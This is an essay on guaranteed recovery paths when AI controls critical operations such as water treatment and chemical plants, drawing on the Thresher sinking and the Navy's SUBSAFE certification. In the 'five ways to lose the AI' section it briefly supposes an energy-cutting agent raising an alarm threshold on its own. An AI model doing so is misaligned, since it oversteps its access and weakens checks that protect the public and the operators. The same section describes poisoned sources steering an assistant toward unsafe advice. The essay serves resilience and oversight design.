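# Designing guaranteed recovery paths when AI systems control critical operations

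## AI in control of critical operations, and what a recovery path is

A critical operation is an activity whose interruption or loss of control endangers life, health or an essential service. Examples include supplying drinking water, balancing a power grid, running a chemical plant and keeping patients alive in intensive care. Computers have run large parts of such operations for decades, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Since about 2018, some operators have handed parts of the work to AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data and are harder to predict in situations nobody foresaw. If such a system fails, something else has to be ready to take over.

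An operator can try to show that the AI will not fail, or that the operation will survive if it does. The US Navy took the second approach with SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine can recover from flooding, whatever the cause. The two approaches need different evidence, and most of what companies have published about AI in their plants concerns how well the AI performs.

### The control loop

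River water carries fine clay and algae that don't settle on their own. To remove them, a water treatment plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump together, then lets the clumps sink and filters the water. It then disinfects the water with chlorine. Control loops govern these steps. In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator (a valve, pump or motor) makes the correction before the sensor measures again.

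Many control loops need no AI. Ordinary feedback control at the Hwaseong water works in South Korea adjusts the chlorine dose to keep the treated water at 0.8 parts per million, according to the lecture slides *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*. Coagulant is harder to control because the right dose depends on several properties of the raw water, and the result shows only after the water has settled. Operators used to set the dose from laboratory tests, reference tables and experience. They needed more than 30 minutes to respond when the river changed suddenly, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by the state water company that owns Hwaseong.

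Operational technology is the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. The 2025 guidance on AI in such systems from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, adopts a similar definition, which covers programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment. An error in operational technology can therefore have physical effects, such as opening a valve.

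### Four roles for AI

How much an operation loses with its AI depends on the AI's place in the loop.

When the AI has the least control, it recommends a setting and a person decides whether to apply it. If the recommendations stop, the operators can choose settings themselves, provided they still know how.

An AI can also set targets for conventional controllers. It might choose the pressure that a pumping station should hold, while a controller keeps the pressure at that level. If the AI stops sending targets, the controller keeps using the last one, which is fine until conditions change.

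Direct control removes that layer, so the AI itself calculates the valve position or dosing rate. If the AI stops, nothing controls the valve or the dosing unless engineers have provided a substitute.

In its widest role, AI acts as an agent that has access to many systems, such as control screens, maintenance records and schedules, and chooses its own steps toward a goal. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks industrial agents on five levels. Agents at the lowest level assist a human operator, those at the fourth coordinate several processes and information systems, and those at the fifth also improve their own knowledge and strategies over time. An agent that fails may leave unfinished work in several systems.

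Vendors use "agent" more loosely, often for a program that controls one piece of equipment, so a product's label is a poor guide to its role. The role also doesn't determine how closely people supervise the system. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify AI in infrastructure by what the human does: takes no part in routine operation, supervises with the power to override, approves each action, or sets overall goals and limits. They accept full automation for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where a person is too slow, provided safeguards are built into the design. For the same reason, a human operator cannot be the fallback in such tasks, at least for the first seconds.

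### Where AI runs a plant today

The longest documented case of AI control in the chemical industry is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, on a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller for those valves on a simulator of the plant, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score best. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, after which the controller began operating the valves directly. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, after a field test of almost a year.

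*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes the safeguards around the AI. Fixed rules limit its commands, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop a dangerous action) stay active, and operators can stop the AI and return to the conventional control system. The article reports a first run of 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and more than four years of routine use without problems from the model. This is good evidence that the AI seldom fails, but much weaker evidence that the return to conventional control works, since nobody needed it during those 35 days. Maintenance shutdowns have presumably given the operators some practice at switching since then, though only when the column was being shut down anyway.

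A larger installation followed in 2025 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learning controllers of the same type now run acid gas removal, the process that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to preserve its safety functions. While its evaluation was still under way, the company reported that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and needed far less manual intervention (Yokogawa, 2025).

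Hwaseong's AI has the widest scope, covering all eight treatment processes, from the inlet valves to the ozone dose, and computing new settings every one to five minutes. Shin lists 43 K-water plants with the system. In May 2025 the city of Daejeon put a narrower system, which controls only coagulant, into full operation at its Wolpyeong works, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Accounts differ on what backs up the AI at Hwaseong. According to the lecture slides, duty operators step in when necessary. Blue Dot Network, which certified the plant in 2025, praises it in the case study *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* because it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". Shin gives a dollar figure for the savings in chemicals, inspection and electricity but describes no fallback.

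*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is the fullest and oldest public description of a fallback. In 2016 Google had an AI that advised operators on cooling its data centres, and by 2018 the AI was issuing the commands itself. Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors from the cloud and picks the actions that should use the least energy. The system checks those actions against limits that the operators defined, and the on-site control system then checks them against its own limits. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control passes smoothly and automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then take over. The weakness is that an AI that stays within its limits but does its job badly would not trigger the automatic transfer. Meta's *Simulator-based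 reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports a related use of learning controllers in the company's data centres.

AI rarely controls critical operations directly. In a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 industrial decision-makers, 61% said their organisations run AI in live operations (RCR Wireless, 2026), but that figure covers far more than control. A closer measure comes from Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, which found that 18% of surveyed manufacturers use physical AI or closed-loop systems, in which the AI's output acts on the process, while 42% use machine learning of some kind. The examples of AI use that CISA and its partners list are mostly fault detection, maintenance forecasts and advice. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of real deployments. Power grids still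 relied on human operators and pre-programmed rules when Dalrymple (2025) argued, in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, for giving AI a larger role.

Control by language models is even newer. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes experiments in which these models adjust heating and ventilation or coordinate a production line. The water industry may adopt this kind of control soon, though. K-water agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop frameworks for autonomous plant operation, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). K-water (2025) also plans to expand unmanned operation step by step.

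### Five ways to lose the AI

The easiest loss to notice is an outage. Google's cooling AI runs in the cloud, so an operator loses it if the connection is cut. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The supplier can also withdraw the AI by retiring a model or ending a contract, or because its government orders it to. An operator may get months of notice before a withdrawal, or no notice at all.

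Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish failing to act from acting wrongly. Acting wrongly is harder to notice, because the AI keeps running. At a water works, either can result from a faulty sensor or from water unlike any in the training data. The coagulant model at Hwaseong sorts raw water into ten types by cloudiness, acidity, electrical conductivity and temperature. Its engineers chose those four measurements from 26 candidates, and on test data the model accounted for at least 90% of the variation in past doses. However well the model fits past data, it would not adjust the dose if the river changed in a way that affected none of the four.

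With slow drift, no single output looks wrong. The river's catchment changes or the plant replaces a pump, but the model still assumes the old conditions. Its settings get a little worse each month, and people get used to them.

An attacker may want the AI to look as if it is working normally. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) warns that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops. Lee heads Dragos, a firm that sells security for such systems. Attackers do not need to reach the plant itself. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it and loses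 control of the outcome, even though the AI only gave advice.

Finally, an AI can act outside its instructions even when no one has attacked it and no part has failed. Thapa and colleagues list misaligned objectives as one of the ways people lose effective authority over a system. How far an AI can depart from its instructions depends on its access. A controller that operates two valves can do little, but an agent told to cut energy costs and given access to the alarm settings could raise the threshold of an alarm that keeps interrupting its work.

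Better assurance would make all five rarer, but operators would still need something to hand control to. Dalrymple wants mathematical proof that an AI's actions keep a grid within safe bounds, but such a proof holds only while the grid matches the mathematical model, so operators would have to monitor constantly for a mismatch. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a learned controller is fit to run. In trials on papermaking and a standard chemical process, its rate of wrong approvals was 4.4%. If the result is inconclusive, conventional control is to run the process instead.

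### Detect, switch, run, restore

The fallback is whatever runs the operation, or brings it to rest, once the AI no longer does. It is one part of the recovery path, which is the full series of steps that brings the operation back under safe control. There are four steps, which a storm at a water treatment works like Hwaseong can illustrate. Suppose the river turns muddy and the AI doses too little coagulant.

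A person or device first has to detect the failure. The settled water becomes cloudier than its target, but only after the badly dosed water has crossed the basin. An alarm that relies on the AI's own reading of the river may never go off.

Next comes the switch, which has two halves. The AI must lose its authority over the dosing pump, and the fallback must gain it.

Once the fallback takes over, it has to run the plant, whether for an hour or for weeks. Hwaseong can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day and, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's notes on the plant, has a staff of 25 working in teams of four. Operators used to need 30 minutes to correct a dose by hand. At full capacity, about 5,400 cubic metres pass through the plant in that time, and the AI would have updated its settings between 6 and 30 times. A team of four can surely dose coagulant by hand, but it may not be able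 to take back all eight processes at once in a storm, and doing so gets harder with every process the AI takes on.

To restore normal operation, engineers have to find the cause of the failure before they return control to the AI. Restarting a model that has drifted doesn't correct the drift, and after an attack the saved copy of the model may be corrupt too.

An off switch does at most the first half of the switching step, and operators need some other way to know when to press it. It stops new commands, but the AI at Hwaseong also draws up schedules for the filters and sludge collectors, and a schedule already sent may keep running after the AI is switched off. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* states the requirement in its title. The dosing pump may also hold its last setting, which is the wrong one in this storm. Google's override does more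 because it passes control directly to working rules on site.

Few companies seem to have rehearsed recovering from an AI failure. In Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 62% of manufacturers were focusing AI on their operations, but only 7% had a tested plan for an AI incident.

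## The loss of the Thresher and how SUBSAFE certifies recovery

The US Navy created SUBSAFE after it lost the Thresher, a nuclear submarine whose last means of recovery had never been fully tested. On 10 April 1963, after nine months of repairs and alterations at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, the Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. It was the first submarine of its class. Published naval references put its test depth, the greatest depth at which it was allowed to operate, at 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), compared with 700 feet for the submarines before it.

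### Three ways back to the surface

A submarine crew can respond to flooding in three ways, none of which worked on the Thresher. They can close valves to isolate the leak, point the bow up and drive to the surface under power, or blow the main ballast tanks, which means forcing compressed air into the tanks to push out the seawater and make the boat light enough to rise.

Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's account of the loss but cautioned that nobody knows the exact cause. The Thresher had about 3,000 pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure and sealed with melted silver alloy. One or more of them probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. Then ice blocked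 the air pipes to the ballast tanks.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *57-years later* reproduces a timeline of the Thresher's loss from the findings of the Navy's court of inquiry. At 9:11 the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water stopped running at fast speed. At 9:13 the Thresher told its escort ship, the Skylark, "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow." Just after 9:18, about seven minutes after the loss of the pumps, instruments picked up a disturbance that may have been the hull imploding.

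The Thresher's crew was not ready to stop a leak in that time. In a drill at the pier before sea trials, they took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in the engine room, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute by a volunteer team that sued the Navy for the court's records. The shipyard had changed much of the piping, and the crew had had little chance to learn the new layout. The chief engineer asked for more drills and didn't get them. The court thought water had come in through a hole two to five inches wide. By the standard formula for flow through an opening, a hole that size at 1,300 feet lets in about 7 to 40 tonnes of water a minute. If the crew had taken as long as they did in the drill, the boat would have taken on roughly 130 to 800 tonnes before they isolated the leak.

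The Thresher needed steam to drive itself to the surface. When a reactor shuts down automatically, control rods stop the nuclear reaction, and under the procedure of the time the crew then had to shut off steam to the engine room, which protected the reactor but stopped the propeller. A reactor core keeps giving off heat for a while after shutdown, and Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, testified that this heat could make enough steam to bring the boat to the surface. His organisation had already worked out a procedure for using it, which he had authorised for one other submarine, the George Washington. The Thresher dived deeper and needed the procedure more, but had no approval to use it. According to a later article by the same team for the U.S. Naval Institute (2023), the Navy approved the procedure for all its nuclear submarines after the loss,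 and nothing it has released explains why it waited.

Running the cooling pumps at fast speed probably made things worse. At that speed they drew so much power that only the steam-driven generators could supply it, so if the generators stopped, the pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. At slow speed they could have run from the battery. Officers had chosen fast speed in 1961 so that the boat could accelerate at once in an emergency. The extra speed would have helped little, and the choice made propulsion depend on generators that a reactor shutdown would stop.

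### The blow system and the test on the Tinosa

The Thresher's only remaining way to surface was to blow its ballast tanks. Before 1963, crews tested ballast blow systems for only a few seconds, at shallow depth. According to a history article by the U.S. Navy, nobody had tested the Thresher's air system at full blow from test depth.

A short, shallow test hides the effects of ice and pressure. Compressed air cools as it expands through a narrow opening, and any moisture in it can freeze there, but the ice takes time to build up. At 1,300 feet the pressure is about 40 times that at the surface, so a given quantity of air takes up about a fortieth of the space and pushes out about a fortieth as much water. A system that looks powerful near the surface may barely lift the boat from test depth.

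The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* gives 19 April, nine days after the loss, as the date when engineers ran a longer blow on the Tinosa, a sister submarine still under construction at Portsmouth. The court found that ice blocked and ruptured strainers in the air lines in about 30 seconds. But according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020), Zack Pate, the lieutenant who supervised the test, recalled in 2018 that the air stopped and started every few seconds for six minutes, until the team gave up. By then the system had done a tenth of the work its designers intended.

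Either result would doom a flooding submarine. Pate's version fits better with the reports of listeners on the Skylark, who described air flowing to the Thresher's tanks in bursts.

The engineers then opened the air lines and found conical strainers, along with orifice plates, which restrict the flow of air. Joseph Yurso, the shipyard's duty officer on the day of the loss, explains in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017) that the strainers kept dirt out of delicate valves and the plates were there to keep the strainers from collapsing. Neither the design engineers who planned the test nor the Tinosa's crew had known about them. The Thresher's crew, for whom dirt was a familiar problem, had checked before sea trials that the strainers and plates were in place.

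So parts that protected the valves in ordinary use choked the air supply in an emergency. A test on the Tinosa revealed this at the pier because it ran for as long as a real emergency would.

The Thresher might have been lost even if its pipes had been clear. Computer studies of recovery from 1,300 feet showed that it carried too little compressed air and released it too slowly. Those studies were not finished until a year after the boat entered the shipyard for the last time.

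### What remains disputed

The Navy still stands by the court's conclusions, a spokesperson told The Independent. Critics mostly doubt the first step in the court's account, the flooding. Bruce Rule, the acoustic expert who gave evidence to the court, says that the Navy's underwater microphones did not record the strong, resonant sounds that a major flood would have made. The Skylark's crew heard air and the collapse of the hull, but no flooding. The research team thinks it more likely that the boat had become about 9 tonnes too heavy through smaller leaks and a failure to pump out enough water as it descended. A two-inch hole at test depth would let in that much water in under a minute and a half.

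An analysis on NavSource, a naval history site, adds that "minor difficulties" would be a strange way to describe flooding at 1,300 feet. But Zeb Alford, an officer who prepared Navy testimony on the loss, recalled hearing a tape of the captain reporting flooding in the engine room. His recollection appears in NavSource's *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection for the fiftieth anniversary, and a memory that old is weaker evidence than a message the court included in its timeline.

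The order of events is uncertain too. The Day's *'Minor difficulties' enigma remains 55 years after Thresher tragedy* describes the blow stopping after 90 seconds, before the reactor shut down. The court was not sure whether the cooling pumps had stopped or only slowed. Rule says the chart the Navy released is not the one he analysed for the court, so outsiders cannot check his reading. The court warned against blending fact with conjecture.

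### Recoverability and reliability

In all these accounts, the boat ended up too heavy, without propulsion and unable to blow its tanks. The Navy could require that a submarine be able to surface from test depth with a certain amount of water inside, which makes sense whether the water comes from a bad joint, a cracked hose or a valve that someone left open. If the Navy had tried to prevent another loss only by removing the cause, it would have had to pick one from a disputed list, and the next submarine might have flooded for some other reason.

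Recoverability means that an operation can still reach a safe condition after a failure, whatever the cause. It differs from reliability, which concerns how seldom something fails. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions.

A system can be reliable and still end in disaster. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected the signal, but the software treated it as proof of touchdown and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. No part had failed, and the software had done what its specification required. Conversely, a system that always fails into a safe state may break down every week and never hurt anyone.

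Reliability and recoverability can also conflict. The strainers on the Thresher made its air valves more reliable but made the submarine harder to recover. An engineer who looked only at how often the valves broke would have considered the strainers an improvement.

Some invented numbers show why recovery can be the cheaper thing to buy. Suppose that each of 3,000 joints has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a deep dive. The chance that at least one fails is

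1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

If any failure sinks the boat, the chance of losing it is also 3%. To reduce that to 0.03% by improving the joints, the shipyard would have to make every joint 100 times less likely to fail. A recovery system that works 99 times out of 100 achieves the same reduction, since 3% × 1% = 0.03%, and it also helps with failures unrelated to joints. The multiplication is valid only if the flood doesn't also damage the recovery system. In the Navy's account, salt spray from the Thresher's flooding disabled the propulsion the crew needed to escape.

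A requirement that a submarine can recover from flooding, whatever the cause, still has to specify how much water comes in, how fast, and how deep the submarine is. The Thresher was already recoverable in a weak sense, because its blow system could deal with a minor leak. The operator of an AI-run water works would have to be just as specific, for instance by requiring that staff can bring the water back within limits after 30 minutes of wrong dosing. That requirement would apply whether a bad sensor, slow drift or an attacker had caused the error, but it would not cover a whole day of wrong dosing.

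### What SUBSAFE covers

The Navy first changed the submarines. It installed an emergency blow system with large pipes that carry air from the storage bottles to the ballast tanks by a short route. It added hydraulic valves that close off openings in the hull even if the boat's main hydraulic system has failed, put spray guards around the reactor control panels, and gave crews the residual-steam procedure. The crew of the Lincoln tried the new blow system at test depth, where it would have to work. Dick Vopelak, the diving officer, recalled a deafening noise and a depth gauge that seemed to take forever to move one foot before the boat began to accelerate upward.

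SUBSAFE is meant to ensure that such equipment works on every boat, year after year. The Navy set it up in June 1963, less than two months after the loss, and issued the certification rules that December. When Sullivan testified 40 years later, no submarine certified under them had been lost. Most of what outsiders know about how the programme works comes from the Navy or from people it briefed. Besides Sullivan's testimony and Leveson's chapter, the fullest description is a report by NASA (2002), which had sent a team to see what it could learn from the programme. These sources describe what the rules require better than they describe how often people break them.

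SUBSAFE covers only keeping seawater out and recovering if it gets in. Because this includes some prevention, it applies to the joints as well as the blow system. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not cover whether the submarine completes its mission. Leveson argues that this narrow scope makes the programme practical, because the Navy could hardly apply the same rigour to everything on board.

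Under SUBSAFE, the Navy aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", a phrase to which Sullivan attaches no number. The assurance is "reasonable" because nobody can guarantee a submarine against every possible flood, and "maximum" because cost and schedule are not supposed to be excuses for doing less than is possible. The Navy provides it by certifying each submarine on delivery and keeping it certified for the rest of its life.

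The Navy applies SUBSAFE's strict rules within a certification boundary, which covers the structures, systems and components that watertightness and recovery depend on. These include the pressure hull, the emergency blow system and pipes that carry seawater. Diagrams in "boundary books" show what is inside the boundary, so workers can check whether a particular valve falls under SUBSAFE before they work on it.

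The SUBSAFE boundary has moved as submarines have changed. When the Navy gave the Virginia class computerised steering and diving controls, for example, it had to decide how to certify software that could affect recovery. A team wrote ten rules, with the overarching rule that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies design, material, fabrication and testing. The design includes drawings and system diagrams, which must stay up to date for as long as the submarine is in service. To certify material, inspectors follow each part from the purchase contract through delivery and storage to installation, so that the right alloy ends up in the right place. In fabrication, for instance, welders must qualify in the specific procedure for the job, and the shipyard must calibrate its measuring instruments. Testing starts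 with single components and ends with the whole submarine at sea.

Certifying only the material or the installation of a recovery system is not enough. The Thresher's strainers may have had no defects in either, and the air still would not have reached the ballast tanks. Only a realistic test was likely to reveal that.

### Objective quality evidence

All four kinds of certification depend on objective quality evidence. NASA defines this as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or in words, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Typical examples are a weld record, pressure test readings and a signed form listing the parts in an assembly. Sullivan said that without this evidence, the Navy has no basis for certification, however good the work was and whoever did it.

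The court's 1963 findings show why the rule is needed. The shipyard's pressure-test records for the Thresher's seawater pipes were so poor that the court had trouble working out which joints had been tested. Ultrasonic testing, a newer and better method, could find bad joints that had passed a pressure test, but the yard used it on only 145 of the joints it had not otherwise worked on, because testing more would have delayed the boat. About 14% of those 145 joints were below standard.

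Many senior officers were not worried. They reasoned that a joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to test depth, explosive shock trials and a pressure test. That was sensible, and it may have been right about most of the joints. But it relied on past success, as does citing an AI controller's long run without a takeover, and SUBSAFE would not certify a joint on that basis.

Probability estimates don't count either because, according to Leveson, others usually cannot verify them. An inspector can remeasure a weld and compare the results, but cannot measure a submarine's 1 in 10,000 chance of sinking. That figure comes from a model, and it is only as good as the modellers' list of possible causes and their guesses about which failures are independent.

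From the 14% failure rate among the 145 joints tested, Sullivan extrapolated that the Thresher might have had more than 400 bad joints. Even if the tested joints were typical of the rest, sampling error means the number could have been anywhere from about 250 to 600. That estimate is a strong reason to keep a submarine in port, but it doesn't identify which joints are bad or show that any particular joint is good.

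The shipbuilders do use probabilities in other work. NASA found that Electric Boat, which designs and builds submarines, predicts rates of hardware failure and human error, and ranks risks by likelihood and consequence. Those estimates help engineers decide where to focus their effort.

Objective quality evidence shows only that people met a requirement, so it is useful only if the requirement is right. A signed record that the Thresher's blow system had worked for a few seconds in shallow water would have been true and verifiable, but it would not have shown that the system could work at 1,300 feet. The crew's check that the strainers were in place was also good evidence, but the arrangement it confirmed was dangerous.

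### Keeping a submarine certified

A SUBSAFE certificate describes a submarine's condition on one day, and later work can make it inaccurate. The Navy addresses this with re-entry control, the rules for any work that changes, or might change, something inside the SUBSAFE boundary.

Suppose a shipyard has to replace a seal in a seawater valve. An authorized person first approves the job and its written instructions. The mechanic follows them, records what was done and signs for it. The yard tests the valve and records the results. A person who had no part in the work then checks that the records are complete, and the job stays open until every required signature is there. These records replace the earlier evidence about the valve, which the repair made obsolete. During the Thresher's nine months at Portsmouth, by contrast, the yard changed a great deal of piping without keeping the records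 up to date.

Parts also wear out when nobody touches them, so the Navy schedules inspections and tests for the hull and for everything that recovery depends on. Each has a card specifying when, where and how to do it, and what result is acceptable. The crew can do some of them, but others have to be done in a shipyard. If one is missed, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive unless headquarters approves a waiver.

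Two kinds of audit check whether all of this is happening. In a certification audit, the auditors examine one submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They sample evidence and installed equipment across the boat and follow at least three critical components in depth. Overhauls shorter than six months get a local audit instead of one from headquarters.

A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or Navy headquarters itself. The auditors check whether its procedures can produce work that the Navy can certify, and they watch some of that work in progress. The two audits find different problems, because a badly run yard can produce a good submarine by luck and even a well-run yard can make a mistake on one boat.

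According to Leveson, a typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, and about 80% of them come from other SUBSAFE facilities. They know the work and take what they learn back to their own facilities. They might go easy on colleagues because their own facilities will be audited too. Leveson says the audits aim to make submarines safer rather than to blame individuals, which probably makes people more willing to admit problems. Auditors must still base each finding on a clear breach of a requirement or label it a suggested improvement.

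### Who can stop certification

Under pressure to get the Thresher back to sea, the Navy decided in 1963 not to test more of its joints. It has since divided the authority for such decisions among three parties.

The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality, and has the strongest reasons to want it finished. The technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides which designs are acceptable, and the programme manager can choose only from those. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and checks that the other two comply. A programme manager who is behind schedule cannot drop a test without a waiver from the technical authority, which must first identify the risk and make sure it is acceptable. Waivers happen, but the Navy treats them as exceptions.

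Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the other two parties in the room. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. A second review follows the trials, and the submarine may operate without restrictions only after that review.

The separation was less complete for submarines already in service. When the NASA team visited in 2002, the safety office and the managers of those submarines belonged to the same directorate and reported to the same admiral. NASA concluded that the office kept its independence anyway. For new submarines, the safety office reported through the Chief of Naval Operations and the programme managers through an Assistant Secretary of the Navy.

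## What SUBSAFE's record shows

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard and had no SUBSAFE certificate. Sullivan gave Congress these figures in 2003, and they still hold. At a memorial for the Thresher in April 2025, an admiral said the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, according to NAVSEA (2025), the command that runs the programme. *We Will Never Forget* (Demo, 2026), a Navy report on the next year's memorial, credits SUBSAFE with keeping the fleet safe from a similar event for more than 60 years.

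The exact count depends on what qualifies as a loss. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, points out that some boats sank before they entered service or after they left it, and that the Navy raised others and used them again. Up to 1963, he lists 12 commissioned submarines that sank outside the Second World War and at least six that the Navy lost by accident during it, which makes at least 18 rather than 16. The later count excludes the Guitarro, a nuclear submarine that flooded and sank at a shipyard pier in 1969, because it was unfinished. These differences don't change the contrast between the two periods much.

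### What zero losses can prove

At the old rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years to 2026. If losses came at random at that rate, the chance of one or none would be about 1 in 60 million. The drop in losses is too large to be luck, so something must have made submarines safer.

Losses per submarine-year, meaning one submarine in service for one year, are a better measure than losses per calendar year, because a bigger fleet has more chances to lose a boat. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-* gives yearly fleet sizes from 1917 to 2001, so it doesn't cover the earliest of the 16 losses, in 1915. For later years, NAVSEA's *Fleet Size* (2015) lists 72 submarines and *Active Ships in the US Navy* (2021) lists 68, so 70 a year is a fair estimate.

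| Period | Submarine-years | Losses outside combat | Losses per 1,000 submarine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917–1949 | about 2,800 | 13 | 4.7 |
| 1950–1963 | about 1,500 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1964–2026 | about 6,300 | 1 (Scorpion) | 0.16 |

For certified submarines the number of losses is zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. Suppose a certified submarine has the same chance p of being lost in any year. The chance of no losses in N submarine-years is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

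(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

The published fleet sizes include uncertified boats, which were common in the 1960s. Leaving out every year before 1974 reduces N to about 5,000 and makes the upper limit 3/5,000, or 0.06% a year. That is about a sixth of the average rate from 1917 to 1963, but it would still mean losing a submarine about every 24 years in a fleet of 70. The true risk may be far lower, but 63 years without a loss cannot prove that it is.

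Operators of AI have much less experience to draw on. If all 43 of K-water's AI-equipped plants ran for a year without a serious failure, the same formula would show only that the annual risk per plant was below about 7%.

The formula also assumes that submarines fail independently and are exposed to danger all year, but they are not always at sea. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operational days in ten years to maintenance delays and waiting at the pier. Subtracting those days lowers the total of some 700 submarine-years by only about 41, though scheduled maintenance would lower it further. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because submarines share designs and suppliers, and a bad batch of steel can end up in many hulls at once.

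### Why losses fell

Submarines were already getting safer before SUBSAFE existed. From 1950 to 1963 the Navy lost only two, the Thresher and the Stickleback. The Stickleback lost power and surfaced in front of another ship, which rammed it. The loss rate in those years was less than a third of what it had been before 1950.

The loss rate then fell by another factor of eight, but that second drop is calculated from only three sinkings. If the risk had stayed the same from 1950 to 2026, and the three losses had happened at random over those 7,800 submarine-years, the chance of two or more happening before 1964 would be about 10%. Starting the count in 1949 adds the Cochino, which sank after battery explosions, and lowers the chance of a split this uneven to about 3%. Any "before" period that ends with a disaster will also look worse than usual. The evidence that the risk fell after 1963 is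 decent, but much weaker than the comparison with 21 expected losses suggests.

The causes of the early losses also suggest other explanations. Of the 12 sinkings that Cox lists outside the Second World War, five involved collisions with other vessels, one was a grounding and one was caused by the fire on the Cochino. Only the other five involved the kind of flooding or hull failure that SUBSAFE is mainly meant to prevent.

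Nuclear propulsion removed some of the old dangers. A diesel submarine has to run its engines at or near the surface, where ships can hit it. It also needs a large air intake, and flooding through it sank the S-5 in 1920 and the Squalus in 1939. A nuclear submarine can stay deep for weeks and needs no air for its reactor. Better training and navigation presumably also helped, as did the depth limits the Navy imposed right after it lost the Thresher.

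Nuclear power alone did not make submarines safe, however. Cox's list includes five Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines that sank in service between 1970 and 2000. Fire or explosion caused four of those losses, and the fifth boat, K-429, sank during a test dive. American submarines also had serious fires, including one on the Bonefish in 1988 that killed three of the crew, but none of these submarines sank. SUBSAFE does not cover fire or weapons, so the Navy must have avoided such losses by other means or by luck.

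Two of the Soviet boats, K-219 and K-278, sank after reaching the surface, so surfacing had not yet brought their crews to a safe state. On K-278, 42 of the 69 crew died, many of them from cold while they waited for rescue.

### The Scorpion

Leaving the Scorpion out of the certified total is correct, but it makes the programme look better than it was. *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999), a history based partly on Navy memoranda, explains why the boat was uncertified. The Navy wanted its submarines to spend less time in shipyards, so it postponed SUBSAFE work on some of them and chose the Scorpion to test a shorter overhaul. The work took eight months and cost $3.2 million, most of it spent on the reactor, whereas a normal overhaul took almost two years and cost more than $20 million. The Scorpion went to sea without a working emergency blow system or the new emergency valves for shutting off seawater.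 The Navy didn't expect to certify it fully until 1974.

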